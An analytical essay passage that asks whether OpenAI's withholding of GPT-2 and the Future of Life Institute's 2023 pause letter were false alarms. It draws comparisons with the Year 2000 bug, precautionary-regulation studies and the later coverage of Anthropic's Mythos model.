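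Other forecasts from that spring had the same weakness. Struckman and Kupiec cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could cause 300 million jobs to be "lost or diminished". The figure is less precise than it sounds because it combines jobs that disappear with jobs that lose a few tasks, which are very different outcomes for workers.

The political half of the prediction has less support, even though FLI singled out democracy. AI can change people's minds in experiments, but most of the propaganda campaigns that investigators have caught reached almost nobody.

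### Claims in the FAQ

FLI published its answers to common questions on 31 March 2023, nine days after the date on the letter. It made claims there that were easier to prove wrong than the letter's, perhaps because it was replying to specific objections.

One objection was that a pause would let other countries catch up. Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google that year to warn about AI, opposed the pause because the research would happen in China instead. FLI answered that six months "is not long enough for others to 'catch-up.'" This is a conditional forecast with a stated period, but nobody paused, so it was never tested. The gap between countries can be measured, though, and gives some idea of what would have happened.

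Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. If American laboratories had paused for six months while Chinese ones kept up their usual pace, a rival seven months behind would have ended one month short of the American level, and a rival 14 months behind would have ended eight months short. A rival four months behind would have caught up two months before the pause ended. FLI wanted the pause to cover every important developer, so that rival would then have had to stop too. This arithmetic assumes that Chinese laboratories don't depend on copying new American models. If they do, a pause would have slowed them as well.

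FLI's answer was therefore reasonable on average, but it would be riskier today. Epoch AI also found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have been four months behind closed models on average. If the companies with closed models stopped for six months and nobody else did, developers of open-weight models would probably catch up.

FLI also wrote that it was assuming artificial general intelligence (AGI) was possible and would come "sooner than many expected". It described AGI as a system competitive with the best humans at almost any task, and added, "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this." FLI's doubt was about a fact, so a reader can at least tell what being wrong would look like. That makes it more useful than OpenAI's doubt about whether withholding GPT-2 was the right decision, which no event could settle. But FLI gave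 no date and didn't say who the "many" were, so nobody can tell when it would have to concede.

Tegmark was more specific that September. In an interview, *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), he cited a prediction on the forecasting site Metaculus of AGI by 2026, with superintelligence expected within a year after that. He said he did not know when it would happen, but thought it "quite likely that we're very close", and reported that company leaders and colleagues now spoke of one or two years. Two years later, in September 2025, no system matched the best people at almost every task. Yet in the same interview Tegmark said that experts had recently thought AGI that could master language well enough to fool a human was decades away, "and then GPT-4 gave us that". By that definition, the forecast had already come true. By the FAQ's definition, AGI has still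 not clearly arrived in late 2026, although the speed of progress favours FLI's view over that of people who expected AGI to take many decades.

FLI also claimed that training computation was a good proxy for a model's power. That was fair in 2023, but newer models can also become more capable by doing more computation while they answer. Epoch AI doesn't use its score-based method on these reasoning models for this reason. If governments had based a lasting pause on training computation alone, developers could have made considerable progress without exceeding the limit.

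Finally, FLI believed that the companies would like a pause and kept going only because of competition. That is hard to test, because a company that wants to stop but feels unable to behaves much like one that doesn't want to stop. A year later, Aguirre wrote that leading developers had shown "beyond all doubt" that they were committed above all to speed and their own advantage. He did not mention the FAQ's more charitable view of them. In 2026, Anthropic and employees of several AI companies called for ways to slow development, which gives the FAQ's view some support.

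The table lists the main claims from the letter, its earlier version and the FAQ.

| Claim | Could it fail? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems are becoming human-competitive at general tasks | Yes, though "becoming" is loose | Held, and progress has sped up |
| Laboratories are in an out-of-control race | Partly, since "out-of-control" is a judgement | Companies were racing to release products; OpenAI was not training GPT-5 |
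| Nobody can understand, predict or reliably control the systems | Yes, once someone sets a standard | Largely held for understanding; too strong for prediction; depends on "reliably" for control |
| AI can pose profound risks | No | No outcome could contradict it |
| The four rhetorical questions describe real prospects (implied) | No, because they have no date | Open |
| Some laboratory is training a system more powerful than GPT-4 (implied) | Yes | Probably true of Google |
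| OpenAI is training GPT-5 (earlier version only) | Yes | False, according to Altman |
| AI will cause dramatic economic and political disruptions | No, because it has no date or size | Some evidence on entry-level jobs, less on politics |
| Six months is too short for other countries to catch up (FAQ) | Yes, but only if a pause happens | Lapsed; reasonable given the average gap |
| AGI will come sooner than many expected (FAQ) | Only loosely | Progress was fast, but AGI has not clearly arrived |
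| Training computation is a good proxy for power (FAQ) | Yes | Fair in 2023, less so for reasoning models |
| The companies would like a pause (FAQ) | Hard to observe | None paused; some later asked for ways to slow down |

### What the signers meant

In spring 2023 Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two MIT students, asked early signers of the letter what they had meant. They emailed the first hundred with public addresses and nearly every early signer at MIT, 143 people in all. Thirty-seven contributed, 21 in conversation and the rest in writing, and all approved how the study presented their views.

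Struckman and Kupiec found that almost none of the signatories they studied had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and that a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter evoke. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". One person had not read the whole letter. The signatories signed anyway because they thought development was moving too fast and wanted developers, regulators or the public to notice. They worried mostly about nearer problems, such as misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the power of a few large companies.

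The sample is small, and only about a quarter of the people contacted took part. FLI had personally approached many of the early signers, so they may differ from the tens of thousands who signed later. The study was a course paper by students who openly shared the signers' wish to slow down. That sympathy gave them little reason to exaggerate how much the signers disagreed with the letter, which makes that finding more believable.

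Some signers showed how a person can support a pause without expecting disaster. James Koppel, whose main worry was extinction, argued that people should not build powerful AI if there is even a 1 percent chance that it would wipe out humanity. Someone who accepts that threshold for action could demand a halt while thinking that humanity would very probably survive. Elon Musk reasoned similarly in June 2023, when, according to Mollman, he called a positive outcome the most likely one but wanted to reduce the chance that something would go wrong. Critics who treat the signatures as tens of thousands of predictions of doom are therefore mistaken, at least about the signers who explained themselves.

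A few signers were bolder than FLI about shorter-term harms. Vardi expected phishing emails to become more common and more convincing soon. Phillip Isola of MIT thought it "a sure thing" that many countries would adapt these models for war. Neither gave a date, but both described events much easier to recognise than "profound risks".

Musk also said that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" and had wanted to put his view on record. Tegmark told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause either. He mainly wanted to "legitimize" the worry, so that people could discuss slowing down without being dismissed as scaremongers. He thought the letter was an overwhelming success by that measure, and pointed to Senate hearings and a poll in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause.

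Tegmark said this after the six months had run out, when it was convenient to claim a different goal. In March, FLI had written that its "central hope" was for the companies to stop and coordinate. The two statements don't quite conflict, because one can hope for something without expecting it. The students' interviews also support Tegmark, because the signers were already saying in the first weeks after the letter that they expected no pause.

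However, signatories who were sure that no pause would happen had little reason to consider its drawbacks. The signatures are therefore good evidence that many experts were worried, but not that they had weighed the danger against the drawbacks of a pause.

### FLI's own review

On the letter's first anniversary, Aguirre listed the risks again instead of checking whether the letter's claims had held up. His list included a danger that the letter had not mentioned, that AI would help terrorists build biological and chemical weapons. He concluded that the letter's proposals were "more urgent than ever".

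FLI had set no deadlines, so no prediction was due by March 2024. But Aguirre could have reported whether the catch-up claim still looked right, or what had happened to jobs in the first year. Jack Clark did better when he looked back at GPT-2, because he admitted where OpenAI's evidence had been weak and its timing wrong.

The same month, the Future of Life Institute told newsletter readers in *A pause didn't happen. So what did?* (2024) that "far more than we could have predicted" had happened since the letter. FLI meant this as good news about efforts to address the risks, and did not compare these developments with its predictions.

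## What the absence of harm shows when a precaution was taken or refused

Suppose an engineer advises two dam owners to lower their reservoirs, and only the first does. If both dams are standing a year later, the second dam's survival is much better evidence about whether the engineer was right. OpenAI resembles the first owner because it held GPT-2 back, and the laboratories that kept training after FLI's letter resemble the second.

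| | Nobody sees harm | Harm occurs |
|---|---|---|
| **Precaution taken** | Either there was no danger or the precaution worked | The danger was real and the precaution was too weak |
| **Precaution refused** | Counts against the warning, if the harm was due by now | The danger was real, though the precaution might not have stopped it |

The earlier arithmetic on likelihood ratios shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a warner thinks a breach is 50 percent likely if the water stays high, a sceptic thinks it is 0.1 percent likely, and both agree that lowering the water prevents nine breaches in ten. If the owner refuses and the dam holds, the outcome favours the sceptic by 2 to 1. If the owner lowers the water, the warner's estimate falls to 5 percent, and a year without a breach favours the sceptic by just 1.05 to 1. People therefore learn less from the absence of harm after a precaution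 when they think the precaution is more effective.

One way to address this is to find places that faced the same danger and did little about it. The Year 2000 computer bug is a good test case because some countries spent heavily on repairs while others made little effort.

### The Year 2000 bug

Programmers in the 1960s saved expensive storage by writing years with two digits. Many of their programs were still running in the 1990s and would read "00" as 1900. A computer that made this mistake could get someone's age wrong, reject a valid credit card or put new records in the wrong order.

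The Y2K warning had a date, which both AI warnings lacked. Australia's Treasury said the timing was "known precisely", according to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*. The size of the expected harm was much less clear, with predictions ranging from wrong dates on invoices to the collapse of civilisation.

The US Commerce Department estimated that American government and business spent about $100 billion on the Y2K problem, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). Worldwide estimates range from $300 billion to $500 billion, but there is little evidence for them.

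Some of that money clearly prevented failures. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes a Swedish nuclear utility that tested its reactor's computers by setting them forward to 1 January 2000, and they shut the reactor down. When Chrysler ran the same test at an assembly plant, the security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving. Britain's Ministry of Defence found a fault that would have disabled its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles. Thomas ran the accountancy firm Deloitte's international Year 2000 business, so he had reason to think well of the repairs, but the tests are still good evidence because people saw the systems fail.

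Most of the Y2K failures after midnight were small. A video shop in New York State, for example, charged a customer $91,250 for renting a film for 100 years. One failure was serious, because software in nine British hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and more than 150 of them got wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome. A botched repair also stopped the Pentagon from processing satellite intelligence for two and a half hours.

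There were probably more failures than anyone recorded. The Senate committee noted that companies and governments had no incentive to report them, and that 32 countries declared none on the official international website, although reliable news services had found many in those countries. Small failures such as payroll errors could be fixed quietly, but no government could have hidden a national blackout.

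### Countries and firms that did little

The best-known sceptic, the Australian economist John Quiggin, points out in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that Italy's official Year 2000 body first met in February 1999, and that its head thought only 15 percent of Italians knew what the bug was. Eastern Europe almost ignored the problem. In November 1999 a British task force advised travellers to stay out of Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. Nothing much happened in any of these countries, or in the many small businesses and schools that had not prepared. Quiggin concludes that most of the money was wasted. He would have repaired a few critical systems in advance and fixed the rest only if they failed.

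The Senate committee admitted that the lack of trouble abroad was "somewhat surprising". It suggested that outsiders had known little about how computerised these countries were, that many of the countries had made a lot of repairs in the last two months, that multinational companies had fixed their own foreign sites, and that staff had stood by to run systems by hand. Late starters could also use methods and software that others had paid to develop. Thomas reports that repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996 but eventually only a few pennies.

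Italy was not really an untreated case either. Thomas cites 1999 spending per telephone line, a rough way to allow for how many computers a country had. The United States spent about $195, Venezuela $38, and Italy $97, which is still half the American rate. Still, Quiggin makes the good point that if Italy could rely on other people's work, Australia could have considered doing the same. He also finds it absurd to explain Italy's luck by a lack of computers, and notes that countries with older systems should have had more trouble.

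Evidence from before the date is more useful because nobody could adjust it to fit the outcome. Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, had taken the bug seriously enough that it influenced his purchase of a country house with a wood stove and a well. In July 1998 he put the chance of serious national disruption at about 5 percent and the chance of no measurable damage at 20 percent. He also noticed that British companies were spending heavily while their counterparts in South Korea and the Czech Republic, with similar equipment, did nothing, and he wrote that they "could not both be right".

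Cambridge then surveyed its systems in more than 150 departments, colleges and institutes. Three weeks before the new year, Anderson (1999) reported in *The Millennium Bug* that none of the bugs found so far would have seriously disrupted the university even if everyone had ignored them until January. But the survey is limited as evidence against the whole effort, because manufacturers had supplied fixes for all the major equipment that needed them, so Cambridge was benefiting from other people's precautions.

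Tests of embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and factory machines, support the same conclusion. The most frightening scenarios depended on these chips failing. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2 to 3 percent of them to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, according to the Senate committee, testing had lowered the prediction to 0.001 percent.

The Y2K bug was real and repairs to some critical systems were worth doing, but a good deal of the other work could probably have waited, though nobody knows how much. The Senate committee judged that the spending was justified, but it relied on what experts had told it in 1998 and early 1999. That supports the decision to spend, but doesn't establish whether the danger was as large as the experts thought. Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste?* complains that the committee avoided any deep inquiry into the spending and that no other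 institution had looked into it since.

Quiggin thinks incentives explain a lot of this. A manager who skipped the repairs risked a lawsuit if anything broke, while one who overspent could always credit the programme for the lack of failures. In a later piece, *Y2K*, Quiggin recalls that "everyone claimed victory" when the day passed without incident. John Koskinen, who led the American effort, said afterwards that the world as people knew it would have ended if nobody had done any more work after early 1998. People did do more work, so no outcome could have proved him wrong.

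### GPT-2 after November 2019

For the first six months after OpenAI's announcement, few people outside the company could use anything like the full GPT-2, so the lack of reported misuse in that period is weak evidence of how dangerous the full model was. OpenAI's precaution was always partial. It weakened further in late August, when two students released a full-size copy, and ended in November, when OpenAI released the full model.

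That makes the period after November 2019 a fair test of GPT-2 itself. Anyone who believes that withholding it prevented a disaster has to explain why the disaster did not happen a few months later, once the model was freely available and spammers and propagandists were still active. Jack Clark, who in 2024 traced most of the misuse to far better systems, would probably have mentioned a GPT-2 disaster if there had been one, so the claim that the delay prevented one is weak.

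The test can only rule out harm that somebody would have noticed, and OpenAI's monitoring of forums could easily have missed a careful user. A few thousand fake reviews might have gone undetected, but people would have noticed a collapse of trust in online news. Once better models were available, a propagandist also had little reason to choose GPT-2, so the absence of observed harm in 2024 is much weaker evidence about the model than it was in early 2020.

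A more promising defence is that the delay gave people time to prepare. This could explain why nothing terrible happened even after the full release, because safeguards might have been in place by then. But it needs the kind of evidence that the Year 2000 repairers had, who could name the machine, the fault and the test in which the machine failed. OpenAI's defenders would need to name a safeguard built between February and November 2019, show that its builders would not have finished it in time without the delay, and find an attempted misuse that it stopped or weakened.

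The candidates so far are poor. OpenAI's detector would have flagged far too many human writers on an ordinary website. The discussions with the Partnership on AI about when researchers should publish may have helped with later models but did nothing to stop spam. Eight months after the warning, the federal website that Max Weiss tested still had no defence against machine-written comments. If Vanya Cohen was right, the delay even slowed work on defences.

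Large platforms could still provide better evidence. The case for the delay would be much stronger if their records showed that they tightened checks on new accounts in the summer of 2019 because of GPT-2, and that those checks then caught people using the model.

### The pause that never happened

FLI cannot say that a pause prevented a catastrophe, because no laboratory paused. A defender of the letter could credit something else, such as the companies' own safety testing or the government measures on Anthony Aguirre's list, but that would be a new claim, and the defender would have to say which measure stopped which accident.

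If a precaution is refused and no harm follows, that ought to count against the warning. How much it counts depends on when the harm was supposed to occur, and FLI never said. If FLI had written that a catastrophe would probably follow within a year unless the laboratories stopped, that forecast would plainly have been wrong by March 2024.

We can partly make up for the missing date by considering different yearly risks. About 3.7 years passed between the letter and early December 2026. Someone who put the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent a year would have seen a 96 percent chance of getting through that period without one, so its absence favours a sceptic who saw no risk at all by only about 1.04 to 1. At 10 percent a year it favours the sceptic by about 1.5 to 1, and at 50 percent by 13 to 1. The years since the letter are therefore strong evidence against the view that catastrophe was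 imminent, but hardly any evidence against the view that it was unlikely in any given year.

Even this is a little unfair to FLI, because it assumes that the risk is the same every year. FLI was worried about systems that would become more powerful. If the danger grows with their abilities, the early years were the safest, and the absence of harm in them is weaker evidence against FLI's warning.

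A warning of extinction is also hard to test by its outcome, because anyone who checks it will find that humans have survived. Smaller harms, such as a serious accident with an AI system that its developers could not stop, make a better test because many people would be left to report them.

Harm would not vindicate the whole letter, either, because it would confirm the danger but not the usefulness of a six-month pause.

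### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) collected 88 cases that critics had described as overregulation and found only four false alarms, in which the precaution turned out to have been unnecessary. Two of the three researchers later reexamined the cases for the European Environment Agency.

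Their definition has two parts. Regulators must have acted against a suspected risk, and later science must show with "high confidence", meaning at least 67 percent, that the activity did not pose it. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, relied on international scientific reviews where they could, then on national ones, and on journal articles where neither existed. They sorted the cases like this:

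| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms were saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize called Southern corn leaf blight.

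Sometimes we can tell that a precaution was not the reason harm failed to occur, as with swine flu in 1976. That January, a new strain similar to the one behind the 1918 pandemic infected soldiers at a base in New Jersey, and one died. President Ford decided to vaccinate all 200 million Americans. The programme had reached 40 million when officials suspended it because of a possible link to a rare and sometimes fatal nerve disease. The flu did not return that winter anywhere in the world. Vaccinating a fifth of Americans might have slowed an epidemic in the United States, but it cannot explain why there was none in other countries.

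Hansen and Tickner still doubt that Ford's decision was an overreaction, given what scientists knew at the time. But one government adviser had proposed a more cautious plan, to make the vaccine and store it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Others thought distributing it would take too long once those signs appeared.

Hansen and colleagues chose their 88 cases from precautions that critics had complained about, not from a random sample. The figure of four in 88 therefore measures how often those complaints held up, and doesn't directly measure how often regulators are wrong. It also includes 56 cases that ended up as neither a real risk nor a false alarm. Without them, four of 32 cases, or one in eight, were false alarms.

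Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, raises the more basic objection that the reviewers called some risks "real" without evidence of actual or potential harm. For instance, he says they treated deliberately pessimistic regulatory assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. He writes that even a nonexistent risk can count as real by such criteria, which might be why they found so few false alarms. Hansen and Tickner accept that sorting the cases is somewhat subjective and that other researchers might get a different number, but they stand by the overall result.

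Their standard of proof also makes false alarms harder to identify, because it is difficult to show that something is harmless. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans. A mistaken precaution can therefore remain among the undecided cases for decades.

Neither GPT-2 nor the pause letter could count as a false alarm under this definition, whatever happened afterwards, because no regulator acted on either. OpenAI restricted its own product, and nobody imposed the pause. The definition would also exclude the scare about the MMR vaccine. Large studies found no link between that vaccine and autism, and vaccination rates in Britain fell anyway, so an alarm can be both false and harmful without any regulator acting on it.

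The sociologist Allan Mazur's method is better suited to judging warnings, as opposed to regulations. He studied 31 public controversies about health risks between 1948 and 1971. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, he chose cases a generation old because time and better knowledge had made many of them easier to judge.

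## How critics came to count both as false alarms

Allan Mazur waited a generation before judging the warnings in his study, but critics judged the pause letter within three months. Many people still judge GPT-2 by a phrase that OpenAI never used in announcing it. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor the letter gave a dated forecast of disaster, so anyone who called either one a failed prediction had to add something to it. Some writers made the wording firmer. Others treated a request as a prediction, added a deadline, or tested the warning against a bigger disaster than the one it described. Few did all of this, but later critics could build on what earlier ones had added.

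### "Too dangerous to release"

In February 2019, OpenAI said it was holding GPT-2 back because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". News outlets turned this into "too dangerous to release". The Guardian's headline on 14 February, the day of the announcement, put "may be" before the phrase. The next day, the Independent ran Cockburn's *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (2019), which omitted "may be". Cockburn also attributes this view to the creators in his opening sentence, but none of his quotations from OpenAI contains it. On 17 February, TechCrunch published *OpenAI Built a Text Generator So Good, It's Considered too Dangerous to Release*, a headline that omits who considered it so.

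OpenAI was partly to blame. It had emailed selected journalists in advance, under embargo. According to The Next Web, half of the email was about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of releasing such models in general, and this mixture did a lot to cause the confusion. OpenAI said afterwards that it was not completely sure GPT-2 was safe, but had not meant journalists to think it knew the model was dangerous. It said it was more worried about text generators in general than about this one.

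The two are very different. Someone who sees a 3 percent chance of serious harm isn't sure that a model is safe, but most people who read that a machine is "too dangerous" will imagine a much higher chance. An accurate summary could have been just as short. CSET's *GPT-2 kickstarted the conversation about publication norms*, from a Georgetown University research centre, gives OpenAI's reason as the possibility that the model "might be used" to produce deceptive or abusive text.

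By November 2019, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had called one version of the phrase an "overwrought headline" in *Can a Computer Ever Learn to Talk?* (Mitchell, 2019). But Mitchell also tested the 774-million-parameter model by giving it the false statement that vaccines cause autism. After several attempts, it produced a fluent passage supporting the claim, with links to two real scientific papers on other subjects. Mitchell wrote that this made OpenAI's hesitation easier to understand.

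The phrase "too dangerous to release" began as newspaper wording, but writers kept using it after the corrections. In December 2022, Shibuya's *GPT-2*, a technical introduction subtitled "Too Dangerous To Release", supported the claim with a quotation from OpenAI that doesn't contain it. In April 2026, The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* put the phrase in quotation marks and attributed it to OpenAI. Two months later, Marcus's *The revenge of Claude Mythos* used it almost as the title of OpenAI's post, referring to "the original 2019 GPT-2 is too dangerous to release blog post".

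The paraphrase "too dangerous to release" has some basis, though. It can mean simply that the risks of publishing something now are greater than the benefits. OpenAI must have thought roughly that, or it would have published the model, so it can't disown the implied claim. But the headlines left out OpenAI's statement that it was "not sure" about the decision, and its concern with large language models as a class. Both details matter in checking whether the warning was wrong.

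### A request becomes a prophecy

The pause letter is mostly a request, so critics had to change it differently. Reason's article, *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* (Bailey, 2023), places the letter alongside a list of failed prophecies, under the subheading "Doomsayers have a long track record of being wrong." Besides Ripley's prediction about species extinctions, Ronald Bailey cites the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who in 1963 put the odds at "about three to one" against humanity surviving the century. He also cites the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Russell and Ehrlich both named an event and a period, and Russell also gave odds. The sentence Bailey quotes from FLI, that AI systems "can pose profound risks", gives neither a period nor odds.

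Bailey also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who considered a pause insufficient. On 29 March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in Time magazine that "we are all going to die" if developers went ahead. This is much closer to a forecast, since it has an event and a condition, though no date. The forecast was Yudkowsky's, not FLI's. Bailey distinguishes the two, but a reader who sees both on the same page could easily remember a single group that demanded a halt because everyone was about to die.

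Bailey's list also proves less than it seems to. Russell gave humans a one in four chance of surviving, so their survival favours the forecast of someone who had ruled out extinction over his by 4 to 1. That is decent evidence that Russell was too gloomy about nuclear war, but weak evidence about how well different people judged a different technology 60 years later. Bailey also picked these forecasts because they had failed. A fair estimate of how often doomsayers are wrong would have to include warnings of smaller disasters that did happen.

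People also exaggerate older fears into predictions of doom. At the New York Times's DealBook Summit in December 2024, the venture capitalist Sarah Guo said that people had once considered "everything from trains to electricity" the end of the world. Some Victorian doctors worried that the jolting of trains could drive passengers mad. New Yorkers demanded that companies bury their overhead cables after a series of deaths, including that of John Feeks, a lineman electrocuted in front of a crowd in 1889. Neither group was predicting the end of the world, and the New Yorkers were right that the cables were dangerous.

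Bailey's better argument doesn't depend on any failed prediction. He objects that being confident of an AI system's effects in advance, as FLI demanded, would take nearly perfect foresight, which people don't have. He prefers learning by trial and error, and quotes as a good example Sam Altman's plan to learn by "deploying less powerful versions of the technology". OpenAI had done much the same with GPT-2 in 2019, so Bailey's alternative to the pause looks a lot like the other alleged false alarm.

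### A deadline nobody set

Even when a request is treated as a prediction, it can't fail without a date. TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback*, from late 2023, described critics who rose to fame after ChatGPT's release by "claiming AI would soon kill us", and added that letters calling for a pause had made the idea mainstream. The word "soon" gives that claim a rough deadline. FLI's letter sets none, and comes closest when it mentions nonhuman minds that "might eventually" replace people.

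The only period of time in the letter is six months, the proposed length of the pause, and it was easy to mistake this for a deadline. Months after the letter, Wired remarked that "civilization hasn't crumbled". That was true, and it counts against anyone who expected a collapse in 2023. But suppose a town council asks a builder to stop work on a hillside for six months while geologists survey it. The builder carries on, and six months later the hill is still there. The geologists may have been wrong to worry, but this doesn't show it, because six months was only how long the survey would have taken.

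Something similar happened to GPT-2. The Decoder now says the full release came after "the feared harms never materialized", as if the harms should have appeared by November 2019. But for most of the time before then, hardly anyone outside OpenAI could use the full model.

Critics have also called warnings false before the dates the warners gave had passed. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that AI smarter than humans would probably arrive in 5 to 20 years, which means between 2028 and 2043. By the end of 2024, people were already accusing him of crying wolf.

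FLI could have prevented some of this. It used the word "immediately" in its request but gave no date for the danger, so a reader would naturally guess that the danger was close. If FLI had said it expected the serious risks from systems several years away, nobody could reasonably have judged whether the letter's warning was right in the autumn of 2023.

### "The world has not ended"

At the same summit as Guo, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose described a "crying wolf problem" among advocates of AI safety. He said people were starting to discount the advocates' predictions because systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world". Roose was mainly describing how audiences react. Like the villagers in Roulston and Smith's model, people who have heard many alarms stop responding, and they may do so even if each alarm was a sensible response to a small risk. So Roose could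 be right about the problem even if none of the warnings was false.

His description also shows how the test of a warning can change. None of the misuses on OpenAI's 2019 list, such as spam and fake news, would end the world, so the world's survival is not evidence about them. A critic has to check whether people used GPT-2 to send spam, for example, which takes more work and gives a less striking answer.

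GPT-2 came up again in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software security flaws, and gave access only to selected organisations. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* noted that no major developer had deemed a system too dangerous for the public since OpenAI temporarily withheld GPT-2. "The Mythos Wolf", in the newsletter Stratechery, gave reasons for scepticism but raised deeper concerns if Anthropic was right. Bau (2026) wrote in *Dario's Weird Race to the Top* that "GPT-2 turned out to be fine."

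Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone on 9 June. Marcus treated this as settling the matter, saying that the world had not ended and that Mythos was suddenly "no longer too dangerous to release". He accused the same people of repeating a routine of "scare, hype, release" for seven years. Three of the seven people credited with OpenAI's original post, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, did later help found Anthropic.

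Anthropic had warned, as Scientific American quotes it, that the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". The world's survival doesn't test that warning either. A fair check would look for serious attacks that used such models, and would allow for Anthropic having restricted access for those two months.

Marcus's other result treats the release as an admission that the danger was never real, and it might be one. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* expressed sympathy for people who regard Anthropic's statements as scaremongering for marketing, and Fortune pointed out that the release came just over a week after the company had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. But Anthropic released a version with safeguards, as Marcus mentions, and still restricted Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners. A water company that lifts a boil-water notice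 after installing a filter hasn't admitted that the water was always clean. Whether the safeguards work is a separate question, which people can test.

With GPT-2 there was no filter, because OpenAI released the full model itself. The release suggests OpenAI had become less worried, as it admitted at the time, but doesn't show that the company had been pretending to be worried in February.

### Two meanings of "crying wolf"

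In Aesop's fable, the boy who cries wolf knows there is no wolf. People now accuse anyone whose warning turns out to be wrong of "crying wolf", even if the warning was sincere. Critics of OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 often accuse it of both insincerity and error. Bau, for example, thinks that nothing was really at stake for OpenAI in 2019, that withholding the model "felt like theater", and that the model turned out to be fine.

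The criticism that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 for show and the criticism that its warning was a failed forecast weaken each other. The more the decision looks like it was made for show, the less it reveals about what OpenAI expected. Critics who say OpenAI made a bad prediction have to assume that the warning was sincere.

In 2019, many people doubted OpenAI's reasons for withholding GPT-2. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academics who worked on language were mostly hostile. They thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to generate hype. Matt Gardner, one of them, complained on Twitter that journalists had seen the results early, while no researcher that he knew of had seen the large model. In August, MIT Technology Review summed up the two opinions as "smart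 precaution" and "publicity stunt". Neither side treated the decision as a prediction. That reading became common only later, when people could see that no disaster had followed.

In 2026 Altman, whose own company had withheld GPT-2, accused Anthropic of using fear to market its Mythos model, as Neowin reported in *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Altman had an interest in making the accusation because he runs a competitor, and Anthropic had an interest in impressing customers, but neither interest is evidence of how dangerous the model was.

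### Complaints that don't depend on what happened next

Several other objections to the withholding of GPT-2 and to the pause letter could be correct even if a disaster had followed, and some are stronger than the charge of false alarm.

Mitchell's main complaint was about scientific norms and didn't depend on whether spammers ever used GPT-2. OpenAI presented GPT-2 as research and published an academic paper about it. Researchers expect such a paper to include enough information for others to check the results, which they couldn't do without the weights and the data. The objection was factually correct in February 2019 but mostly stopped applying in November, when OpenAI published the full model.

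Others thought propagandists had never been short of text. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked on Twitter that every new human can also generate fake news, and asked whether people should stop having babies. Howard disagreed and thought such a tool might scale up disinformation by orders of magnitude. But the critics who saw no shortage of text made a falsifiable claim that making it easier to produce would do little for propagandists unless they could also get people to read it. The campaigns that investigators later caught, some of which were replying to their own posts, are good evidence for that view.

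The pause letter drew similar criticism from people who thought it focused on the wrong harms. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in March 2023 that it stressed speculative dangers and neglected existing ones. Emily Bender, a linguist and co-author of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of language models, agreed with FLI that laboratories were in an "out-of-control race". But she also thought, according to PopSci's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, that the people behind such letters misunderstand how the programs work. In the same article, the philosopher Émile Torres accused longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, of promoting advanced AI as humanity's saviour, persuading billionaires to pay for it, and then panicking at the speed of progress.

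Bender and Torres thought people should be alarmed, but about different things or at different people. They were not calling the letter a false alarm, and a critic who lists them among those who "didn't believe the warnings" misrepresents them.

| Complaint | What would help to settle it | Does a year without harm matter? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI wanted publicity | Evidence of what its staff intended | No |
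| OpenAI broke scientific norms | Whether outsiders could check its results | No |
| Cheap text does little for propagandists | Whether campaigns that use it reach more people | Yes, because this complaint predicts little harm |
| The letter named the wrong harms | How present harms compare with the ones FLI stressed | Only for the harms that FLI named |
| The warning was a false alarm | Whether a stated harm failed to occur when it was due | Yes, if the warning had a date |

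### A public search for failed predictions

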